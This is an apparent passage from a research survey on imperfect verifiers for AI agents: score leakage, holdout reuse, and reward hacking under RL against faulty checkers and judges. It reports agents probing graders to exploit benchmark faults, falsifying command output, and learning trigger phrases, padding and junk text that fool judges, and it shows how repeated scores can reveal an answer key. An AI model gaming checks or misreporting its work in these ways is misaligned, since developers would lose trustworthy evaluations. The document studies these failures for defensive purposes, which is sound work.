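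Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would also examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer in an unintended way. According to METR, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they had.

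So the real grader had a serious gap, and the agents didn't use it only because they were mistaken about the grader. The case also shows that agents may go to great lengths to find out how a grader works even when they already have the answers. The counts are approximate because METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. However, the agents' recorded reasoning supports the finding about their motive.

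### What scores and explanations give away

A grader that keeps its checks secret but reports a result after every submission leaks some information about them each time. A pass or fail carries at most one bit. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, so it carries up to 6.7 bits, and separate pass/fail verdicts on 100 criteria carry up to 100 bits.

Exact scores can expose individual answers. Suppose a hidden key contains the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and the grader reports only how many a submission gets right. Changing one answer and resubmitting reveals the correct answer to that question, because the score rises if the new answer is right and falls if it is wrong. About 100 submissions are enough to work out the entire key.

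A written explanation can reveal a check in one step. If an AI judge replies that a report fails to mention currency risk, the agent can add a sentence about it without improving the analysis. Feedback can be useful without being so specific, and most models in the SEAL experiments did better when the audit's scores stayed hidden.

Leaderboards can limit the leak by not responding to most submissions. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard that responds only to clear improvements on the previous best score. In the 100-question example, if the required improvement were three points, changing a single answer would never produce a response.

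*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that this protection can weaken when a benchmark has many criteria, because a submission can then be the best in many ways. If 1,000 equally good submissions received random scores on a leaderboard with one score, only about seven would set a new record. With ten independent scores, about 50 would set a record on at least one of them, so the leaderboard would release information much more often. Having many criteria makes detailed rubrics, like the ones for the investment-banking tasks, informative but also risky to report in full.

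### The best of 1,000 candidates

The theory of what happens when a hidden check is used repeatedly comes from research on data analysis and machine-learning competitions. Developers normally set aside some data, called a holdout set, to test a finished model. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to competitions on the website Kaggle, where scores on a reused test set were often noticeably better than scores on a set used only once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gave a method for reusing a holdout set many times without overfitting to it. Blum and Hardt addressed the same problem for leaderboards that year.

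Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate agents, and each has a 50% chance of passing any given check. The developer scores all of them on the same 100 hidden checks and keeps the best. A typical candidate passes about 50 checks, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that any one candidate passes 66 or more is about 1 in 1,100, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is about 59%. The best candidate therefore appears to pass about 66% of checks, but it would pass only about 50 of 100 new ones.

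In general, if $k$ equally good candidates each pass a share $p$ of all possible checks, and the developer scores them on $n$ checks, the best apparent score is approximately

$$p + z_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of one candidate's score. The factor $z_k$ is how many standard deviations above average the best of $k$ candidates usually lands, about 1.5 for 10 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000. With $p$ at 50%, the formula gives these scores for the winner:

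| Candidates | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 55.1% | 51.6% |
| 10,000 | 69.3% | 56.1% | 51.9% |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks quickly with the number of checks. The formula treats the candidates' errors as independent, but nearly identical candidates pass and fail the same checks, so choosing among them inflates the score less.

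Real candidates also differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile. Suppose their true pass rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of five points, the same as the noise in their scores. The top scorer of 1,000 would appear to pass about 73% of checks but really pass about 61%. The developer would have found an agent much better than average but would overestimate its pass rate by more than 11 points.

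Choosing one winner is a mild form of reuse, because the developer looks at the scores only once. Using the scores to build new candidates can be far worse. Suppose each of the 1,000 candidates is a list of random answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The developer flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50, then lets all the lists vote on each question. The lists now match the answer key about 54% of the time on average, and their combined vote gets about 99 of the 100 questions right. On new questions, the vote would do no better than chance.

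### The same sum for a judge

Now suppose the 1,000 candidates are prompts for an AI judge, and the 100 checks are cases that people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable. If every prompt's verdicts are no better than coin tosses, the best prompt will still agree with people on about 66 of the 100 cases. If every prompt instead agrees with people 80% of the time, which is more realistic, the best will agree on about 92 of the cases but only 80% of the time on new work.

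Choosing the candidate that scores best on the hidden checks inflates the winner's score, whether the candidates are agents or judge prompts. With agents, only that score is misleading, and the checks still work on a new agent that wasn't chosen with them. But a winning judge prompt becomes the verifier, so the verifier is overfitted. A developer who expects it to be wrong on 8% of cases will get errors on 20%, in every product, benchmark or training run that relies on it.

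Labeling more cases helps. Kochelka and colleagues used 540 labels to tune their judge. With that many, if 1,000 prompts each truly agree 80% of the time, the best-scoring one would appear to agree about 85% of the time. Their DeepSeek judge's agreement fell by much more than this gap of about 5 points on new outputs. They revised one prompt repeatedly instead of choosing among 1,000, and a prompt revised to fix particular errors can fit those errors more closely than one chosen without looking at them.

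*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for any prompt found by searching on benchmark examples. Once developers use the examples to choose a prompt, the examples no longer serve only to measure it. The paper's method repeatedly splits the examples, using one part to choose a prompt and the other to evaluate that choice.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026) shows an evaluation method overfitting during an automated search. Running an agent on all 107 tasks of a computer-use benchmark is slow, so the researchers asked a coding agent to find a way to choose 32 tasks that would predict the full score. The coding agent had the results of six models. The harness tested each method the agent proposed by fitting it to five models' results and measuring the error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The agent saw only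 the resulting validation error, and the researchers kept a seventh model's results hidden.

Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the hidden seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. One hidden model can't show whether the final method was slightly better or worse than the original, but the final method was still off by four points there despite its almost perfect validation score. Six validation models were too few for even 34 rounds of selection with a single number as feedback.

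Selection on small test sets also misleads agents that evaluate their own work. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build agents for business tasks, such as checking invoices. Each model wrote an internal test set and kept a new version of its agent only if the internal score rose. Across 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the internal score rose by an average of 16.9 points, but the hidden evaluation score rose by only 3.2.

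The internal sets for this model typically contained eight cases. With eight cases, the score of an agent that is right half the time has a standard deviation of nearly 18 points, so an increase of 17 could easily be luck. Selection probably explains only part of the gap, because tests that a model writes for itself can also be too easy. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11, so the internal tests were somewhat useful for choosing a version, though they greatly exaggerated the gain.

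Reuse like this is common. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that the developers of RoBERTa, a widely used language model, kept the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported its score on the same data.

The harm is often smaller than worst-case theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which seems to contradict the earlier observations about Kaggle. For AI agents that do machine-learning research, the paper's explanation is that successful strategies tend to be simple. If a strategy fits into ten bits, choosing it carries about the same risk of overfitting as choosing among 1,024 candidates, however many experiments the agent ran, because ten bits can't hold the answers to thousands of checks.

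The size of the test set probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates adds 12 to 16 points to the score with 100 labels, but less than two points with 10,000 checks, which would be hard to notice in a competition. Experience with large leaderboards therefore shouldn't do much to reassure a developer who is tuning a judge on a few hundred labeled cases or evaluating an agent on eight.

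### Why leak alarms need human reading

Direct access to hidden checks usually leaves traces in files and trajectories, and developers use software to look for them. Srivastava and colleagues scanned everything the agents in AppSci-Bench could see, including files, model calls and event logs, for words and paths that might indicate a leak. They deliberately made the scan oversensitive. It raised 348 alarms across the seven tasks, but people read each one in context and found no real leaks. For example, the scan flagged the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for the expected answers to test cases they invented.

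Even a much more accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because leaks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs contain a leak, about the rate CAISI found for SWE-bench Verified. A detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of clean runs will raise about 110 alarms, of which about 100 will be false. A developer who discarded every flagged run would mostly discard clean runs, and one who counted every alarm as a leak would overstate the leakage rate elevenfold.

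Language models can do some of the reading, as they did for Pang and colleagues and for CAISI, but they can be as lenient as other AI judges. Hamin and Edelman recommend using AI tools to extend human review.

Automated scans also miss leaks that contain none of the expected words. The AppSci-Bench team kept one log file out of the agents' reach because its name alone would have revealed that the business client they were interviewing was simulated. A model that answers from memory may leave no trace. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts were not fully reliable. METR's automated search found at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts in which agents had falsified the recorded output of a command, mostly in small tests. It missed several others that the investigators found, including one from the agent that had started the message board.

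## What happens when a system is optimized against a verifier's mistakes?

When a system keeps only the outputs that a verifier passes, the verifier's mistakes limit the quality of the accepted work. If training also rewards those outputs, the model may learn to produce more of the flawed work that the verifier passes. The harm depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. Random errors mostly slow training, but an error the model can reliably trigger may ruin it, even if the error was rare at first.

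### Retrying until something passes

The simplest way to optimize against a verifier is to let an agent keep trying until an attempt passes. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$, and the verifier passes correct work at a rate $t$ and wrong work at a rate $f$. The share of accepted work that is correct is one minus the flawed share given earlier:

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With $t$ at 0.9 and $f$ at 0.1, this share is 50% for an agent that is right 10% of the time, and about 16% for one that is right 2% of the time. The number of attempts doesn't change the share. Retrying makes it more likely that something passes, but each new attempt is as likely as the last to be wrong and still pass.

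Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer when the system stops after at most $N$ attempts:

$$S_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pt + (1-p)f$$

Here $s$ is the chance that a single attempt passes, which is 18% for the agent that is right 10% of the time. That agent's chance of success is 9% with one attempt, 43% with 10 and 49% with 20, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%.

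When tasks differ in difficulty, accepted work gets worse as the limit on attempts rises. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

For example, suppose an agent has 100 tasks and is right 50% of the time on half of them and 2% of the time on the rest. With the same verifier as before, the results would be:

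| Attempts allowed per task | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Share of accepted work that is correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 23 | 7 | 76% |
| 3 | 42 | 17 | 71% |
| Unlimited | 53 | 47 | 53% |

If the harm from a wrong result equals the benefit of a correct one, the best limit here is three attempts, even if computing is free. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, when the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the harm was great enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

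The ceiling also means that retries can't always make up for a weak model. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, and only 80% of a weak model's accepted work is correct, the weak model won't catch up however many attempts it gets.

Some systems instead generate a fixed number of attempts and submit the one with the highest score. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it the highest possible score, and no correct output scores as high. A system that picks the best of ten outputs will choose a flawed one about 1% of the time, but one that picks the best of 1,000 will do so about 63% of the time. An error too rare to affect the verifier's measured accuracy can therefore determine most of the results if the system generates enough attempts.

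Whether choosing the top score works in practice depends on the task. In Iyengar's comparison, it gave 86% to 93% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, versus about 81% for accepting whatever AI judges passed. On difficult science questions it gave about 43%, worse than a single judge's verdict.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

An agent's wrong answers pass at a steady rate when it only retries, because retrying leaves the agent the same. Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's rewards to change the agent. In GRPO, one common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

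Random verifier errors weaken this signal without changing its direction. If both error rates are 10%, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. The gap is 0.8 instead of 1, so training still favors correct answers, but less strongly. This gap is called Youden's J. Rad and colleagues show that, in theory, wrong answers disappear if J is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. If J is zero, the rewards favor neither.

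Even when errors are random, a model's performance can depend on the type of error as well as on J. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, a model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

The theory breaks down when the model can influence which errors occur. Suppose a judge passes every answer that opens with a certain phrase and makes no other mistakes. The model is right 60% of the time, and one in 100 of its answers opens with the phrase. The judge's false positive rate starts at about 1%, so J is about 0.99 and the judge looks nearly perfect. But answers with the phrase always receive a reward of 1, while the others average 0.6, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer opens with it, the false positive rate is 100%, J is 0, and the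 reward no longer favors correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile studies that seem to disagree about how much verifier error training can tolerate. The table gives some of the results they collected:

| Error in the reward | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Reversed verdicts on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards |
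| Reversed verdicts on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B collapsed |
| Answer key made up entirely of the model's own wrong answers | Accuracy was 9.8 points lower on average across five mathematics tests |
| Checker that passes answers opening with "Certainly" | Accuracy leveled off at 64.3% |
| Checker that passes answers with the keyword "python" | Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards |
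| AI judge that passes stock opening phrases | 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |

Most of the studies that found an imperfect verifier good enough reversed its verdicts at random, whereas most of the collapses involved a trigger that the model could learn to use. Wrong answer keys fall in between, because the model can't choose which questions have wrong keys, but each wrong key consistently rewards the same wrong answer.

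A trigger does harm only if the model produces it often enough for training to reinforce it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against. The reward for using the trigger also has to be large enough. In the arithmetic experiments with "python" and "Certainly", a trigger that worked only half the time did not spread.

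Models can also learn to avoid false negatives. When a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. Its answers could still be correct, but the checker's error had changed the model's behavior in a way nobody wanted.

A few results don't fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed even though its J of 0.4 should only have slowed it down. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of the loss may come from their training setup, which had a fixed length and lacked a commonly used limit on how far each update can move the model.

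Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, nearly as much as correct rewards did. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result is a reason to distrust training experiments that use this model and test together. The evidence as a whole is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model and most of their tasks were mathematical.

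### Leaky tests that did little harm

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead relied on natural gaps in the tests, training models on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. In an audit of coding benchmarks, Rajan had called for this kind of experiment, which compares training on faulty tests with training on better ones.

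Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, in two ways on the same 250 tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, and the other for passing about 100 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps, then scored both on new tasks with the larger kind of test suite.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but training on them left accuracy on new tasks only 0.20 points lower than training on the larger suite. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would count as no meaningful harm, and the upper bound on the estimated gap was 0.75 points. The result is more convincing because the scoring used the same kind of tests as the larger suite, which slightly favored the version trained on that suite.

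The model didn't become better at exploiting the gaps during training. Wrong programs earned rewards at about the same rate throughout, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and judged only 47.6% of them to be wrong. The others failed because of problems with the larger suite.

The effect was probably small because the errors had little in common. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task usually gets no reward on another, so training may have had no single behavior to reinforce. By contrast, an opening phrase that fools a judge can work on every question. Zhang did not test this explanation, and the study covered only small models, short tasks and fairly brief training. A larger model could find a shortcut that works across many tasks.

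There is some evidence that cleaner rewards help more when agents take many steps. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) reviewed a public collection of artificial command-line tasks and found that more than 60% had at least one quality problem, such as a weak verifier or a mismatch between the instructions and the checks. Training on less than 30% of the collection gave improvements that were, on average, 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another.

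However, the team also removed tasks that a strong model failed twice and added a penalty for repeating the same steps, so the gains can't all be due to better verifiers. The filter also made mistakes because it read the tasks without running them.

### Measuring the true reward exactly

In most training experiments, the "true" score comes from another imperfect verifier, as it did in Zhang's. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing a task where a program can compute the right answer for every case.

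A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain the decisions of an access policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks an agent's actions, by naming the features that mattered. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The model's true score combined precision, the share of named features that mattered, with recall, the share of the necessary features that it named.

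The researchers then built seven faulty verifiers, trained the model against each one for 150 steps, and tracked its true score. That score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs:

| Verifier used as the reward | Its fault | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
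| Recall only | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the explanation | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Noisy reading | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

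Training against the sufficiency verifier did the most damage. In the first run, the verifier's score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. In one case it named eight features when three determined the decision. That explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score, but its true score is 0.55 because its recall is perfect and its precision is only three-eighths. Training against the recall-only verifier led to the same padding.

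The outcome-only verifier failed in a different way, by giving nearly every answer full marks. It rewarded any explanation that stated the right decision, and the model could already state the right decision. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers in a group, and in 137 of the 150 steps there were none. The AI judge and the verifiers with an outdated policy or coarse categories also made mistakes, but they still ranked most explanations correctly, and training against them did little or no harm.

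### What the audit could predict

The selection error in the table is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The researchers measured it on explanations they had constructed, without running the model. They scored the AI judge in a separate audit because it needed explanations for the policies used in training.

Selection error alone was a poor guide to how much damage each verifier did. The outcome-only verifier had by far the highest selection error, at 0.504, but did less damage than the sufficiency verifier. To predict the damage, Arunkumar and colleagues also needed to know how often training would produce a usable signal and whether the verifier tended to score explanations too high or too low. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. An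 overly generous verifier rewards something the model can learn to do, whereas an overly harsh one mostly wastes good examples.

The researchers fitted this relationship after the first set of runs, then tested it on a second software implementation with other models and settings. The sufficiency verifier again lowered the true score, relative to training with the exact reward, in all ten new comparisons, and clearly in seven. But the loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed, and the coefficients in the original formula did not fit the new runs.

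In one comparison, a more capable starting model made the damage worse. With more preparation, Phi-3.5-mini's loss rose from an insignificant 0.017 to 0.087. A model may need to be good enough at the task to find the exploit, so an experiment with a weak model could make a faulty verifier look safe.

The padding carried over when the model was tested on real policies from public software, yet that model had the highest average score of any version. Naming nearly every feature happened to score well on those policies, so the problem would not have been visible from the average score alone.

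### Training against a weak rubric grader

Few real tasks have an exact answer to compare with. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead used a panel of stronger judges as the reference: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with an AI judge marking each rubric criterion as met or unmet. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

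Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just started giving credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
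| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10.3% of all medical criteria. The share of new credits that were wrong is much higher because training favors changes that raise the reward, and the judge credited many of those changes by mistake. The initial 82.9% agreement alone would have given a developer little warning that most of the judge's new credits would eventually be wrong.

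The panel is an imperfect standard, but a separate health benchmark showed the same pattern. There, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. The judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

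Even the stronger judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something and few penalized it for adding a false claim, so a judge could apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer.

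### A flaw that 450 labeled runs would not reveal

Training can expose a flaw even in a verifier that agrees very closely with human labels. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which agents use simulated phone apps to send messages, edit contacts or book rides. The benchmark's ARE Verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of required actions. It uses exact rules for details such as which email the agent replied to, and an AI judge for flexible content such as the text of a message. It also checks the order and timing of actions.

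On 450 trajectories that people had labeled, the verifier did far better than an AI judge that received all the actions and criteria in a single prompt:

| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The AI judge's precision was 0.53, so nearly half of the trajectories it passed were wrong. Together, the figures imply that it passed about a third of the wrong trajectories, while the ARE Verifier passed fewer than 1% of them.

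But when the team used an early version of the ARE Verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to exploit it in search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. The agent filled this message with increasingly complicated code-like text that contained no useful answer but caused the AI judge to pass it. Other tasks usually require several actions, some of which the verifier checks with exact rules, so an error by the judge would not have been enough for the agent to pass.

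The fix was to have the AI judge run a second check on whether a message is written in a sensible style, whatever the task. In later experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. The paper doesn't report how many experiments there were or how long they ran, so a longer run might still expose another gap.

The labeled trajectories came from agents running ordinary benchmark tasks. These agents have little reason to send strings of meaningless code, so a verifier could score 0.99 on their work and still have this flaw. The team had also tested the verifier on altered versions of correct solutions but acknowledges that such tests catch only the behavior their designers expect.

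### Verifier error as agents improve

A verifier can also get worse without any training against it, because it has to judge a stronger model. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers. This false positive rate rose to 83% as the model producing the answers grew stronger.

The decline would be easy to miss because the accepted work can improve at the same time. Suppose the verifier passes 90% of correct answers from either model, and the weak model is right 30% of the time and the strong model 80%. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 55% with the weak model to 81% with the strong one. But that is 25 points above the weak model's own accuracy and only about one point above the strong model's.

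Fixed tests show a similar pattern. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are more likely than a weak model's to handle ordinary inputs correctly and fail only in unusual cases that the tests leave out.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that passing programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. As a rough illustration, suppose the weak model gets 10% of programs right and the strong one 90%, and the tests pass every correct program. With Iyengar's false positive rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

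Some of this decline is reversible if the verifier gives scores instead of a pass or fail. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a weaker and a stronger Llama model using 19 trained verifiers. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of the 19 passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar adjusted the cutoff separately for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine verifiers passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers, which is about what chance would give. The stronger model's answers had mostly received higher scores whether they were right or wrong. A pass/fail test suite has no cutoff to adjust, so developers have to change the tests to catch a stronger model's mistakes.

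## When does a second reviewer help?

A second reviewer helps most when it can check the work against evidence that the first attempt did not use, such as source files. Holding the review in a new conversation also helps and is easy to do. Using a different model helps in some settings, but leading models share many of their mistakes, so a panel of them is much less effective than the same number of independent reviewers would be. There is little evidence that having reviewers argue opposite sides helps.

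LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 325 of whom finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026) reported in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* that 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. In the same survey, 82% said developers also manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

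### Reviewing in a new conversation

A model reviewing its work in the same conversation that produced it still has its earlier output and decisions in its context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by having ten models rate the same work both in the original conversation and in a new one where a user presented it. When models rated their own SWE-bench patches in a new conversation, their scores separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC was 0.92 when the rating came later in the original conversation, and 0.89 when it came in the same reply as the patch.

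The models mostly overrated their own failing patches. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Telling a model that it had written the work did not alone produce the bias, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it. The bias was much weaker when another model had written the work, so developers who test a reviewer only on stored examples from other sources could miss it.

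The evidence that a fresh reviewer finds more errors is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that matched a planted error. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, a single review in the same session scored 27.1%, and a second review in the same session scored 21.7%. The difference between the fresh review and the single same-session review was not statistically significant. Song originally reported a clear advantage for the fresh review over the single review, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors.

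### Bringing in a different model

The best evidence for using a different model as the reviewer comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models were more likely to pass wrong answers that resembled their own, and checking answers from another model family generally improved accuracy more than checking their own. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from reviewing themselves, perhaps partly because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 1–2% of those by the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

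Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, followed what happened after each review. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad problems once, and three reviewers judged the same solutions. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini got one chance to revise it:

| Reviewer | False positive rate | False negative rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
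| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini itself | 15% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 0% | 52% |

Gemini and gpt-oss-20b were about equally good at telling right from wrong answers, with a J of 0.51 and 0.54. But Gemini rejected 18 of its own 52 correct answers. When asked to revise these, it left 15 unchanged and made the other three wrong. The gpt-oss-20b reviews led to 12 repairs and made no correct answers wrong.

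The difference in final accuracy between these two reviewers was not statistically significant. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because gpt-oss-20b may be better at judging this kind of mathematics. Also, 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, which lowered its false negative rate and raised its false positive rate.

### How many votes a panel is worth

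If reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same items, each new one adds less information. Suppose $n$ judges have the same error rate, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of the judges' average error is $1+(n-1)r$ times as large as it would be if they erred independently. The panel is therefore worth this number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

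| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

However many judges a developer adds, the total can't exceed $1/r$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine leading models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli scored each judge 1 on every item it got wrong and 0 on the rest, and $r$ is the average correlation between the scores of two judges. On the main dataset, $r$ was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. On a separate test, in which the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, $r$ was 0.44, which gives 1.99 effective votes.

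The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, although a developer would need labeled cases to know which member was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

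Two effective votes can still be useful, especially if either reviewer can block the work. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and a reviewer passes 90% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. That reviewer alone passes 80 wrong outputs. If a second, equally accurate reviewer must also approve, only 8 wrong outputs pass when the reviewers' errors are independent, and 36 pass when their errors have a correlation of 0.39 within both the correct and the wrong outputs. Even with that correlation, the second reviewer stops more than half of the wrong outputs that the first passed, though it also rejects about 11 correct ones that the first passed.

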